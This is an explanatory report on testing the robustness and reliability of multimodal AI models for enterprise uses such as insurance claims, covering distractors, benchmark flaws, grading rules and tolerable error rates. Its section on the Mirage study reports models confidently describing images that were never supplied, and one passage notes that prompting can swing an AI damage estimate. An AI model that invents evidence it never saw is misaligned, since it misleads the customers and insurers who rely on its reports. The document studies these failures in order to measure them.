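# Reliability of multimodal models in enterprise deployment: measuring robustness as well as accuracy

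## What multimodal models do in companies and how they are tested

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text, and sometimes audio or video, and answers in text. For example, it can answer the question "Does this panel need replacing?" about a photograph of a car door. Companies use these models to process insurance claims, find products from customers' photos, inspect goods on production lines and read scanned documents. They mostly choose a model by its benchmark accuracy, the share of a fixed set of test questions that it answers correctly.

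Real inputs contain a lot of irrelevant context, which is anything that does not bear on the correct answer. The photo of the door, for example, also shows a hedge, a bin and somebody else's van. A model whose answers change when such material is present can do well on a benchmark and still cause problems in use. Researchers have proposed several scores for this sensitivity, but it is not obvious that a buyer would learn anything from them beyond what accuracy already shows.

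The leading multimodal models in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Companies rent these models over the internet and cannot inspect their inner workings. Other models have weights that can be downloaded, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, the InternVL3.5 family and Google's older and smaller Gemma 3. Most published evidence about what happens inside multimodal models comes from these downloadable models, so it applies to the leading commercial models only by analogy.

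### From pixels to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word, each represented as a list of numbers. Images must be converted into the same form. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. A vision encoder divides the image into a grid of square patches and computes numbers that describe each one. A projector, usually a small network, converts those numbers into the format the language model uses for words. The model then joins the image and text tokens into one sequence and writes its answer one token at a time, computing each from everything before it.

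*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gemma 3 encodes images. Its encoder takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels, cuts it into 4,096 patches and pools them into 256 tokens, so each token represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels. Commercial models use more tokens. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude models turn each block of 28 by 28 pixels into one token, and a photo of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels takes 72 × 54 = 3,888 tokens on recent models. OpenAI uses blocks of 32 by 32 pixels. The same photo would need 63 × 47 = 2,961 blocks, more than the 2,500 allowed by GPT-6 Astra's "high" setting, so the service shrinks the photo first. Gemini 4 uses about 1,120 tokens per image by default, according to Google's *Media resolution* guide. These settings matter to a buyer because shrinking a photo can erase small print before the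 model processes it.

The grid does not depend on what is in the picture. *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs* (2026) criticises this design, finding that one large object can fill many redundant tokens, while a crowded image can lose detail because it has too few tokens. If the dent in the 3,888-token photo is 200 pixels across, it covers roughly 2% of the tokens, and the rest go to paintwork, road and hedge.

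All of these tokens then compete for attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes a new one. The model gives every earlier token a score s for how well it matches what the current step needs, and converts the scores into weights:

weight of token j = exp(s_j) / [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_n)]

The weights sum to one, so adding tokens leaves less weight for each. If one useful token has a score of 4 and every other token scores 0, the useful one gets 35% of the weight among 100 useless tokens and 5% among 1,000. A wider photo or a longer letter adds terms to the denominator, which lowers the useful token's weight even though its score stays the same.

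Trained models are much more selective than this toy case. *DRAMA* (2026) covers models that refine a whole answer over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. In these models, the top 1% of image tokens receive about 47% of the attention that goes to the image, and the top 10% receive about 78%. This suggests that the greater danger is a wrong patch with a high score, such as a dent on the neighbouring car, and that a large dull background may do less harm than the arithmetic implies.

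Text also seems to have an advantage over images. *Look on Demand* (2026) reports that text tokens score about 2.5 times as high as image tokens on average before the scores are converted into attention weights, and that the conversion widens the gap. Sammani and Deligiannis found that attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of tokens of a reply, then falls as the model draws more on its own earlier words. Since attention weights are an uncertain guide to what determines an answer, they also deleted every image token partway through the reply. They could remove up to 59% of the input this way with very little loss of performance. An early misreading of the photo may therefore be hard to undo later in the same reply.

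*Latent Noise Mask for Reducing Visual Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that visual clutter lowers accuracy. The researchers trained a small component to estimate which image tokens are relevant to the question, and added noise to the others. Scores on most of their question-answering datasets were 2.4 to 6.4 points higher than those of the same model with ordinary fine-tuning. However, the component learned from boxes drawn around the relevant objects, so some of the gain may come from that extra training information rather than from reducing clutter.

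### Five uses and the clutter in each

Insurance claims mix more kinds of material than most office work. TechTarget's *Why multimodal AI is reshaping enterprise intelligence* says a single vehicle claim can include damage photos, police reports, repair estimates and policy documents. Varier's *Insurers deepen AI adoption to boost underwriting, claims, customer service* reports that the Indian insurer ICICI Lombard uses generative AI in selected parts of its motor business, including claims. Claim photos also show other cars, bystanders, and reflections in the paint that resemble dents, and letters contain apologies, family news and accounts of earlier accidents.

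A customer might photograph a lamp in a friend's living room and use product search to find the same one to buy. The sofa, the books and a second lamp are also in the photo. *PCRI* (Patel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oracle, describes recognizing a product against background clutter as a typical company task. It proposes the Patch Context Robustness Index, which scores how sensitive a model is to the rest of an image.

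Models that read documents have to deal with a lot of irrelevant material. One corporate loss can produce thousands of pages of notices, reports and correspondence, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*. The figure that a claims handler needs may appear once, among dozens of similar figures for other dates and policies.

The camera on a production line is usually fixed, so the background hardly varies from one part to the next. This makes testing look easier than it is, because moving a lamp or repainting a guard rail changes every image even though the product is the same. TechTarget also describes inspection systems that combine video with sensor data and maintenance documents. Their input can easily include records for a neighbouring machine.

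Blind people use multimodal models to tell which tin or bus is in front of them and to read labels. They cannot see the frame to tidy it, so their photos often contain several objects besides the one they are asking about. They also cannot check the answer by looking, which makes a confident mistake about a medicine packet far worse than one about a lamp.

Across these uses irrelevant context takes four main forms:

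- background objects and surfaces
- lookalikes, meaning things of the same kind as the target
- unrelated text, whether in the image or next to it
- surplus pages or images

Jiang and colleagues point out that the same region of an image can be evidence for one question and a distractor for another. A wet road is irrelevant to whether the door is dented, but it matters a good deal to how the collision happened. A tester therefore has to mark what is irrelevant for each question rather than once per photo. Blur, glare and rotation are a separate problem because they damage the evidence itself.

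### Test formats and chance levels

Public benchmarks mostly use four formats. Patel and colleagues sort their 15 benchmarks in this way, and the examples below are theirs.

| Format | What the model returns | Chance level | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | One option from a list | 1 divided by the number of options; 25% for four | AI2D, MMMU, ScienceQA |
| Yes/no | "Yes" or "no" | 50% if both answers are equally common | POPE, HallusionBench |
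| Open question | A word, number or short phrase | Close to zero | ChartQA, TextVQA, VizWiz |
| Captioning | A sentence describing the image | No fixed level; depends on the scoring method | MS-COCO Captions |

For multiple-choice and yes/no questions, a program computes accuracy as the share of answers that match the key. This figure means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from blind guessing. A score of 60% is weak on balanced yes/no questions, where chance is 50%, and fair on questions with four options, where chance is 25%. One common correction subtracts the chance level c and rescales: (accuracy − c) / (1 − c). This turns 60% into 0.20 for yes/no questions and 0.47 for four options. An unbalanced test can also inflate accuracy. If 70% of the photos in a test show damage, a model that always answers "yes" scores 70% without using the photos.

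Open questions need a rule for scoring answers that are nearly right. Gu and colleagues report results on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, as relaxed accuracy, which accepts a number within 5% of the true one. For DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, they use average normalised Levenshtein similarity (ANLS), which takes off credit for each character that would have to change to reach the right answer and gives none if the answer is too far off. Both rules are sensible for research but can mislead a company. Under ANLS, a model that reads the number plate "BX71 KLM" as "BX71 KLN" gets one character in eight wrong and scores 0.875 out of 1, even though it has identified the wrong car.

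An image has no single correct caption, so captions are usually scored by how closely the model's sentence resembles sentences that people wrote for the same image. The score is therefore not strictly a measure of accuracy. Its practical minimum is the score that a generic caption such as "a car parked on a street" would get.

### Accuracy, robustness and reliability

The American standards agency NIST takes its definitions of these three words from an international standard. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (NIST, 2023) defines accuracy as the closeness of results to the true values. A model that correctly grades the damage in 920 of 1,000 photos has an accuracy of 92% on those photos.

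In the same document, robustness is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance" in varied circumstances. When judging individual answers, it is more useful to define robustness narrowly, as how little a model's answers change when the input changes in ways that should not matter. If a model grades a dented door as "repair" but grades the same door as "replace" when a wrecked van is visible behind the car, it has failed on robustness, whichever grade is right. These failures may not show up in accuracy. If background clutter turns 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, 100 customers get a different decision but accuracy stays the same.

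Reliability is the broadest of the three. NIST defines it as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides it into consistency over repeated runs, robustness, predictability (whether the system's confidence matches its success) and safety (limited harm when something goes wrong). If an insurer submits one photo ten times and gets the correct grade seven times, the paper's consistency score for that task is (2 × 0.7 − 1)² = 0.16, where 1 means that the runs all succeed or all fail. A reliable claims system would give the same grade every time, and if a photo was too dark to judge, it would send the photo to a person instead of guessing.

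Robustness is one part of reliability, and an accurate model may be neither robust nor reliable. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. This is a reason to measure capability and reliability separately, but the tests did not involve photographs, so they provide no estimate of how far the two diverge for questions about images.

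### An insurer choosing between two models

Consider a motor insurer, invented for illustration, that wants a model to read the photos customers send after an accident and the letters attached to them. It has narrowed the field to two commercial products, Model A and Model B, at about the same price. For every claim the chosen model has to do four things, one in each test format:

- say whether a named panel is damaged (yes/no)
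- grade the damage as none, scratch, dent or replace (multiple choice)
- find the date of the accident in the letter (open question)
- write one sentence about the damage for the file (captioning)

The system in *Grounding Agentic VLMs with Dedicated Segmentation for Fine-Grained Vehicle Damage Assessment* (2026) reads vehicle photos, at about 1,200 tokens each, and drafts a claim letter. Its language-model steps succeeded 96% of the time. The other 4% failed because cars with many small areas of damage made the input too long. Accuracy computed only from the answers the system returned would leave those cars out.

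The insurer loses time as well as money when the model makes a mistake. In *What Do AI Damage Estimates Bring to the Claims Table?* (Jergler, 2026), Mark Garrett of the research firm J.D. Power says that when a repair shop takes a car apart and finds damage the AI estimate missed, the carrier may need five or six days to get back to the shop. Timothy Wieneke, who runs a claims-services firm, says in the same article that the right prompting can halve or triple an AI estimate for the same work. Wieneke was manipulating the system on purpose, but the insurer's main worry is that an honest customer's letter will happen to contain something that changes the model's answer.

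A typical file holds a photo of a silver hatchback with a dent in its rear left door. A badly damaged van stands behind it. The customer's letter gives the date of the accident and mentions a claim from two years earlier, when a garage replaced the front door. The correct grade is "dent", and neither the van nor the old claim should affect it. On the published benchmarks, Model A scores 92% and Model B 90%, so the insurer's purchasing team is inclined to buy Model A.

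## What a benchmark accuracy score leaves out

The insurer's 92% and 90% are averages over many questions, each asked once. A buyer who sees only the averages cannot tell which answers would change with the background, whether the model needed the photos, or whether it would give the same answers tomorrow. The answer key and the marking program can also be wrong.

### Gains and losses that cancel

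Suppose Model A grades 1,000 photos of cars for the insurer and gets 920 right. The insurer then adds a wrecked van to the background of every photo and asks again. This is a paired test, in which the tester asks the same question with and without a change to the input and compares the answers item by item. The van is a distractor, irrelevant context that the tester adds on purpose. With the van in view, 40 right grades become wrong and 38 wrong grades become right.

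| | Right with van | Wrong with van | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without van | 880 | 40 | 920 |
| Wrong without van | 38 | 42 | 80 |
| Total | 918 | 82 | 1,000 |

change in accuracy = (gains − losses) / questions = (38 − 40) / 1,000 = −0.2 points

share of outcomes changed = (gains + losses) / questions = (38 + 40) / 1,000 = 7.8%

Accuracy alone doesn't show how many grades changed. Model A started with 80 wrong grades that could have become right, so a fall from 92.0% to 91.8% could reflect anywhere from 2 to 162 changed grades. The 38 gains don't show that the model is reliable, because a grade that becomes right only when an irrelevant van appears is right by luck.

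The 7.8% may understate what customers would notice. If the right grade is "dent" and the model's answer changes from "scratch" to "replace", both answers are wrong, so the 7.8% doesn't include the change, even though it alters the repair bill. But a model can give different answers to the same photo, so some of the 78 changes might have happened without any van. The tester has to run the unchanged photos again to find out how many. Two scores explained later, instability and worst-tail degradation, are based on per-question changes like these.

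Real accuracy scores can combine gains on some questions with losses on others. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, ran three small models on the 1,500 four-option questions in the MMStar benchmark, once with the images and once without. The image raised the models' average accuracy on 74.8% of the questions, made no difference on 20.2% and lowered it on 5.0%. Lucky guesses without the image account for some of the losses. Removing the whole image is also a much cruder change than adding a van, so the 5.0% does not estimate how often clutter does harm.

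### Right answers without the image

A model can score well on questions about images without using the images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, tested this by leaving the images out. Its first test, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions about missing images, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from chest X-rays to number plates. The sensible reply is that no image has arrived. A reply counted as a "mirage" if GPT-5, acting as judge, found that it described the missing image without any sign of doubt.

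The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages for more than 60% of the questions on average. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, read a non-existent number plate as BYR 3342, from Texas. When the prompt included a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. If an insurer's photo upload fails unnoticed, the model could therefore still return a damage grade.

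In the second experiment, the researchers ran Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six well-known benchmarks, three medical and three general, with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top of that range.

Part of this is plain chance. A model that scores 75% on balanced yes/no questions with images would keep two thirds of its accuracy by tossing a coin. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) uses a fairer ratio, which subtracts the chance level first:

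corrected retention = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

On MMMU-Pro, a set of four-option exam questions, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without them (829 of 1,730 questions), so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores lowers that share to 45% (22.9 / 51.0). This is well below "70 to 80%", but it still means that GPT-5.1 could earn almost half of its above-chance score without the images. The share also varies by model. On the three benchmarks for which the paper gives counts, Gemini 3 Pro kept only 47% to 55% of its accuracy without images, before any correction for guessing.

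Correct answers given without the image seem to come from more than ordinary guessing. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they left the image out without saying so. They infer that a model behaving as if it had the image uses patterns in the wording that it does not use when told to guess. They have not identified the mechanism. Asking a model to guess is a common way to find questions that need no image, but it probably misses some of them.

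They also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it outscored every leading multimodal model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that a model can score well on the benchmark using only the wording of the questions. It is little evidence of how the other models reached their scores, because they had not necessarily been trained on the benchmark's question style.

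Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 had led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8 points (76.0% to 68.0%), but on the 428 remaining questions it trailed by 1.1 points, or about five questions. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% chance level for five options. Such low scores need careful interpretation, because the cleaning also removes questions that models guessed correctly by luck and probably leaves many whose wording points to a wrong option.

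None of this gives a figure for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which came out after the study. Later work suggests that the behaviour has persisted, and that its size depends heavily on the questions:

- Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, tested five commercial models, GPT-5.5 among them, on questions from ten sources. At least one of the five was right without the image on 46.1% of the questions. The image added 1.2 points of accuracy on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark, and 77.3 points on the scanned documents of DocVQA.
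- *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) ran 28 models on 1,116 science questions. They were right 35.5% of the time with images and 21.0% without, and mentioned the missing image in only 9.2% of the replies.
- *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) introduces a benchmark on which models lost 34 to 61 points without the image even on the easiest version of the questions, so it is possible to write questions that resist guessing.

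For the insurer, the date of an accident in a scanned letter resembles the DocVQA case, because a model can hardly guess it. The damage grade is easier to guess. If the customer writes "there is a dent in the rear door", a model can answer "dent" without using the photo, and the grade will usually be right. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can tell from such a reply alone whether the model relied on the image. To find out, the insurer has to run the claim again without the photo and compare the two answers.

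Asadi and colleagues argue that a high score on an image benchmark is weak evidence that a model uses the images, though they do not claim that models never do.

### One try per question

Most benchmarks report how often a model succeeds on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) argues that such scores measure the best a model can do (its ceiling) and hide what it can do every time (its floor). The paper's benchmark, which Google released in November 2026, has 544 prompts that most people find easy, some with images. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The prompts are grouped into 136 families of four close variants.

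The researchers tested 18 models and scored them in three ways. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Given several tries, these five solved every family of task variants at least once, so they had the necessary ability. When a family counted only if the model solved it consistently, over repeated runs and across the variants, their average fell to 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

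Some drop is inevitable when the test requires several correct answers in a row. If a model is right on 97% of tries and its errors are independent, it gets four in a row right 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. A buyer needs to know whether the errors really are independent. If they are, the insurer can ask three times and take the majority answer, which would be right 99.7% of the time. Voting doesn't help if the model misreads the same photo in the same way on every try.

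The exam results give some reason to expect the second kind of error with images. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. Perception was also the main source of failure in two other benchmarks, though its share was lower. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out programs. Misreading the screen caused 57.1% of failures, most often because the models misjudged depth, and they also frequently misread the results of their own actions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models and attributed 53% of them to perception.

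The exam's percentages don't predict how well a model will do claims work, because the exam concentrates on known weak spots. The researchers kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries. Those weak spots are also changing, as Kelly (2026) reports in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that leading models made significant progress within six months. The exam tests whether a model can repeat a success, so an insurer worried about vans in the background still needs a separate test for irrelevant context.

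### Questions that do not need the image

The mirage study inferred from the models' behaviour that many questions need no image. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, tested this with people. They took 1,000 questions from each of three multiple-choice benchmarks, ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench, and kept only those that most people could answer when shown the image, question text and answer options. Five people then tried each question with the image and options but no question text, and five tried it with the text and options but no image. The majority result in each condition determined how the question was labelled.

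| Label | Image enough? | Text enough? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Yes | Yes | The capital of Wyoming, next to a map with Wyoming highlighted |
| Textual-dominant | No | Yes | The colour of a sidewalk |
| Visual-dominant | Yes | No | The type of shoes a man is wearing |
| Synergistic | No | No | The colour of the chair next to the blue couch |

All three benchmarks contain, in different proportions, questions that require a model to combine the text with the picture and questions that don't. A model gets the same credit for answering "gray" to the sidewalk question as for finding the right chair, although only the chair question requires it to combine the two.

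The labels are somewhat unreliable. Annotators agreed only moderately when they lacked the image or the text, and someone who knows more biology needs fewer diagrams. Language models know a great deal of biology, so the human labels probably understate how many questions a model can answer from the text. *MMGist* (2026) tested models on the text alone and found accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. It attributes these scores to wording that leaves only one plausible option and to general knowledge that makes the picture unnecessary.

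Careful question selection helps. MMStar excludes questions that text-only models could answer, and Degtiarev and colleagues checked how well this had worked. The image made no difference on 303 questions (20.2%), only 3.2 points more than the 17.0% that matched by coincidence when the researchers shuffled the no-image results among the questions at random. On more than half of the 303 questions, all three models were wrong both with and without the image.

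Degtiarev and colleagues also found 134 questions, 8.9% of the total, on which all the models' readable answers agreed with each other but not with the answer key. Some of these keys are probably wrong, but others may be right, because models tend to make the same mistakes. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. Only a person who looks at the picture can tell whether a key is wrong. If even a quarter of the 134 keys are wrong, about 2% of the benchmark's questions have wrong keys, which is as large as the gap between Model A and Model B.

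### Graders that disagree

In the last step, a program marks each reply right or wrong. This is easy when the model answers "B". When the model rambles, the program needs a fallback rule, and these rules differ widely between benchmarks. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) examines the official marking code of eight benchmarks, using stored replies from five open models that fit on a single 16 GB graphics card. Because the replies stayed the same, any difference in the score came from the marking.

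A benchmark accuracy score can include credit for replies that don't answer the question. One question in MMAD, a benchmark for industrial inspection, was whether a part had a defect, with the options "Yes" and "No". A model replied "The object is a nail." MMAD's code picks the option closest in spelling to the reply, however poor the match. It picked "Yes", which happened to be the right answer, and gave the model full credit.

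Under this rule, Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% on MMAD's 1,670 questions and Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1%. When Hasan and Lwowski counted unreadable replies as wrong, the same replies scored 44.4% and 52.2%, or 21 and 22 points lower. The other three models always gave a readable answer letter, so their scores did not change.

Both rules make mistakes. Human readers who could not see the answer key checked 110 of the unclear replies and found that the model had committed to an option in only 23% of them, while the spelling rule had marked 72% as correct. But in 17% of these cases the model had stated the right answer in words, such as "No.", and the stricter rule marked it wrong. Scoring errors can also lower a model's score, as on PMC-VQA, a medical benchmark, where the official code took 19 points away from Llama, mostly by overriding answers that it had already read correctly.

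The audit included no strong commercial models, which follow format instructions more reliably, so the 22 points should not worry a buyer of Claude or Gemini much. The buyer may have to worry, though, that a score can depend on which letter the scoring script takes from a response. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, gave a readable letter every time, but its reasoning also repeated the list of options. Some of MMAD's scripts keep the first letter they find and others keep the last, and the model scored 68.9% under one convention and 78.4% under the other. Any model that writes out its reasoning could have this problem. Hasan and Lwowski recommend that benchmarks report how often the fallback rule is used and give accuracy under at least two rules.

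### What accuracy does well

Accuracy is still the right place to start. Measuring it takes one run through the questions, and buyers can use it to compare models from rival companies on the same scale if the same program scored them all. It is also hard to misread, since a higher score is better and 92% means 92 right answers in a hundred. Robustness scores are easier to misread. A useless model that answers "dent" to every photo would get a perfect score on any paired test because its answer never changes.

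When accuracy is high, it is also true that few answers can switch between right and wrong without changing the score. If a model scores 99% on the same photos with and without the van, at most 2% of its answers can have switched. A later section compares models' scores to examine the separate question of whether more accurate models are also more robust in practice.

Many of these faults seem to affect rankings less than scores. Hasan and Lwowski found no reliable change in the order of the models when they varied only the fallback rule. Zhang and colleagues mixed the questions of SEED-Bench with an equal number of deliberately spoiled ones, and their method could still pick a subset a tenth the size of the original that ranked the models almost exactly as the full benchmark did. In the mirage study, Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after the cleaning. Accuracy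 is therefore a reasonable way to narrow twenty models to a shortlist.

A benchmark accuracy score is much less useful for choosing between two models that are two points apart. To compare them on its own claims, an insurer can score both models' answers with the same program, check a sample of the scores by hand, run every question several times, and repeat the test without the photos. If one model's lead disappears when only the accuracy gained from the photos is counted, the lead came from a difference in how well the two models guess.

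## Setting the reliability a deployment needs

Whether 92% accuracy is good enough depends on the consequences of the wrong answers. A customer who sees the wrong lamp in a search tool can scroll past it, but an insurer whose claims system misreads the date of an accident may refuse a valid claim. Before the insurer tests the candidate models, it has to decide which inputs to expect, which errors matter and how often it can accept each one. If it runs the tests first, it will be tempted to set limits that the model it prefers has already met.

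### The inputs that will arrive

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that anyone testing a system for robustness has to specify which part of its performance must stay stable and which changes in the input it must withstand. For the insurer, ignoring the wrecked van and ignoring the old claim in the letter are separate requirements, because a model that meets one may still fail the other.

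ISO/IEC 24029-3 (ISO, 2025), a draft standard for testing the robustness of neural networks, describes two ways to find the changes that matter. One starts from the intended use and breaks it down into conditions such as weather and lighting. The other starts from failures in the field and works back to their causes. The insurer can do both with its own archive. Staff list what might vary, such as the light, the number of cars in view and the length of the letter. They then draw 500 past claims at random and count how often each variation occurs. A random draw matters because staff remember the strange claims, and a supplier's demonstration photos are probably tidier than the ones customers send.

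The insurer also has to decide how the system should respond to each variation. The draft standard separates stability, where the output must not change, from sensitivity, where it may change within a limit. The grade should be stable when a van appears, but the model's confidence may reasonably fall if the photo is darker. A photo of a motorcycle falls outside the intended use, so the system should pass it to a person. Under the draft standard, this kind of handover counts as a way to achieve robustness, but the insurer then has to test whether the system hands over when it should.

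### What each error costs

A company should not weigh all errors equally, as accuracy does. Tamponi and colleagues compare a video filter for children with a system for spotting shoplifters. The filter should block some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through, while the owner of the shoplifting system may accept false alerts to catch most thieves. The owner of each system has to decide which kind of error to keep rare.

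One way to set a limit is to divide the loss the insurer can accept by the cost of one error:

tolerable error rate = accepted loss per claim / cost of one error

Suppose wrongly grading a dent as "replace" costs the insurer £400, and the insurer will accept an average loss of £2 per claim from this error. The error rate must then be no more than 2 / 400 = 0.5% of claims. If a grade that is too low costs £100 in rework, the same accepted loss gives a limit of 2%. If a wrong accident date costs £1,000 and the accepted loss is £1 per claim, the limit is 0.1%. These figures are invented, but an insurer could estimate its own from past complaints and corrected estimates.

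The two limits on grades allow 2.5% of claims to have a wrong grade. Model A gets 8% of its benchmark questions wrong. If it does no better on real claims, it can't grade damage unaided, and neither can Model B.

The insurer can still use a model that misses a limit if something else catches enough of the errors:

errors that get through = model's error rate × share that the checks miss

If the model misreads 1% of dates and a check catches nine in ten of those errors, 0.1% of dates will still be wrong. The check can be as simple as comparing the date the model read in the letter with the one the customer typed into the claim form. A check by a person is worthwhile when the chance of an error is greater than the cost of the check divided by the cost of the error. If a check costs £3 and a wrong date costs £1,000, it pays to have someone read the date whenever the chance of a mistake is above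 0.3%. It would almost never pay to check a file note that costs £10 to correct, because the chance of a mistake would have to be above 30%.

Some harms can't sensibly be given a monetary value. An insurer may decide that no customer should be refused a valid claim because the model misread a letter, and so require a person to confirm every refusal, however rarely the model is wrong.

### Errors over several steps

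An error rate that looks low for one step can be too high for a whole process. If a process has 20 steps, each succeeds 99% of the time and the failures are independent, the whole process succeeds 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). For the whole process to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.74% of the time. The insurer's process has only four tasks, so at 99% each, the model would get everything right on 96% of claims.

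Multiplying the steps' success rates to get 82% assumes that failures are independent, which they rarely are. The share of claims without an error could be anywhere from 80%, if no two steps ever fail on the same claim, to 99%, if all 20 steps fail on the same claims, so 82% is close to the worst case. A dark photo is likely to spoil both the damage check and the grade, so the insurer's errors will probably cluster in fewer claims. One error can also cause the next, because a model that wrongly reports a panel as undamaged can't then grade the damage correctly. The insurer should therefore measure success on whole claims as well as on each task, and treat the multiplication as a rough guide.

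Many companies limit their agents to short sequences of steps. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which surveyed 306 practitioners and examined 20 deployments in depth, found that 68% of agents in production carry out at most ten steps before a person has to intervene. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, all ten succeed about 90% of the time.

### How many clean trials a low rate needs

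Suppose a model reads the dates in 100 letters without a mistake. This doesn't show that its error rate is below 0.1%, because a model with an error rate of 1% would also get through 100 letters cleanly 37% of the time. The rule of three gives the rate that a clean test can rule out. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives:

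p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate under 0.1%, the insurer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the insurer needs about 4,700 trials in total.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
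|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 950 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Even a model that meets the limit can easily fail this test. A model with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would get through 3,000 letters without a mistake only 22% of the time. At 0.01%, it would still fail about one test in four. To make a good model likely to pass, a buyer has to run a longer test and allow a few failures.

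The trials also have to be of the right kind. Ten photos of the same car provide less evidence than one photo each of ten cars. A test for missed damage needs 300 damaged panels, because undamaged ones can't show whether a model misses damage. Results on 3,000 typed letters provide little evidence about how well a model reads handwritten ones.

The same arithmetic applies to the list of inputs. If none of the 500 claims from the archive shows a reflection that looks like a dent, such reflections could still occur in up to 0.6% of claims. For an insurer with 40,000 claims a year, that is up to 240 claims.

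Some reliability targets are too strict to verify this way. Rabanser and colleagues note that American aviation rules aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing this by counting hours would take three billion flight hours without such an error. When a limit is very low, a company has to rely on independent checks that catch one another's errors, and test each check against a failure rate high enough to measure.

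### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Error rates still do not measure whether the model repeats its successes or can detect its failures. Rabanser and colleagues draw four dimensions of reliability from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and give twelve metrics for them. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Dimension | Metrics | How to compute them |
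|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used | Run each task several times and compare the runs |
| Robustness | Faults, environment, prompt wording | Divide accuracy under the change by normal accuracy, with a cap of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Compare the model's stated confidence with its actual success |
| Safety | Compliance, harm | Count the tasks that break a rule, and rate how serious the violations are |

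Outcome consistency is the per-task score from the earlier example, (2 × success rate − 1)², averaged over all tasks. If two models both have 60% accuracy, one that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks scores 1, while one that succeeds on each task 60% of the time scores 0.04. The first is much easier to work with, because the insurer can find out which claims it fails on and send them to a person.

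The robustness metrics compare averages, so gains and losses can cancel out, as they do in accuracy. In the van test, Model A would get a robustness of 918 / 920 = 0.998 even though 78 of its outcomes changed.

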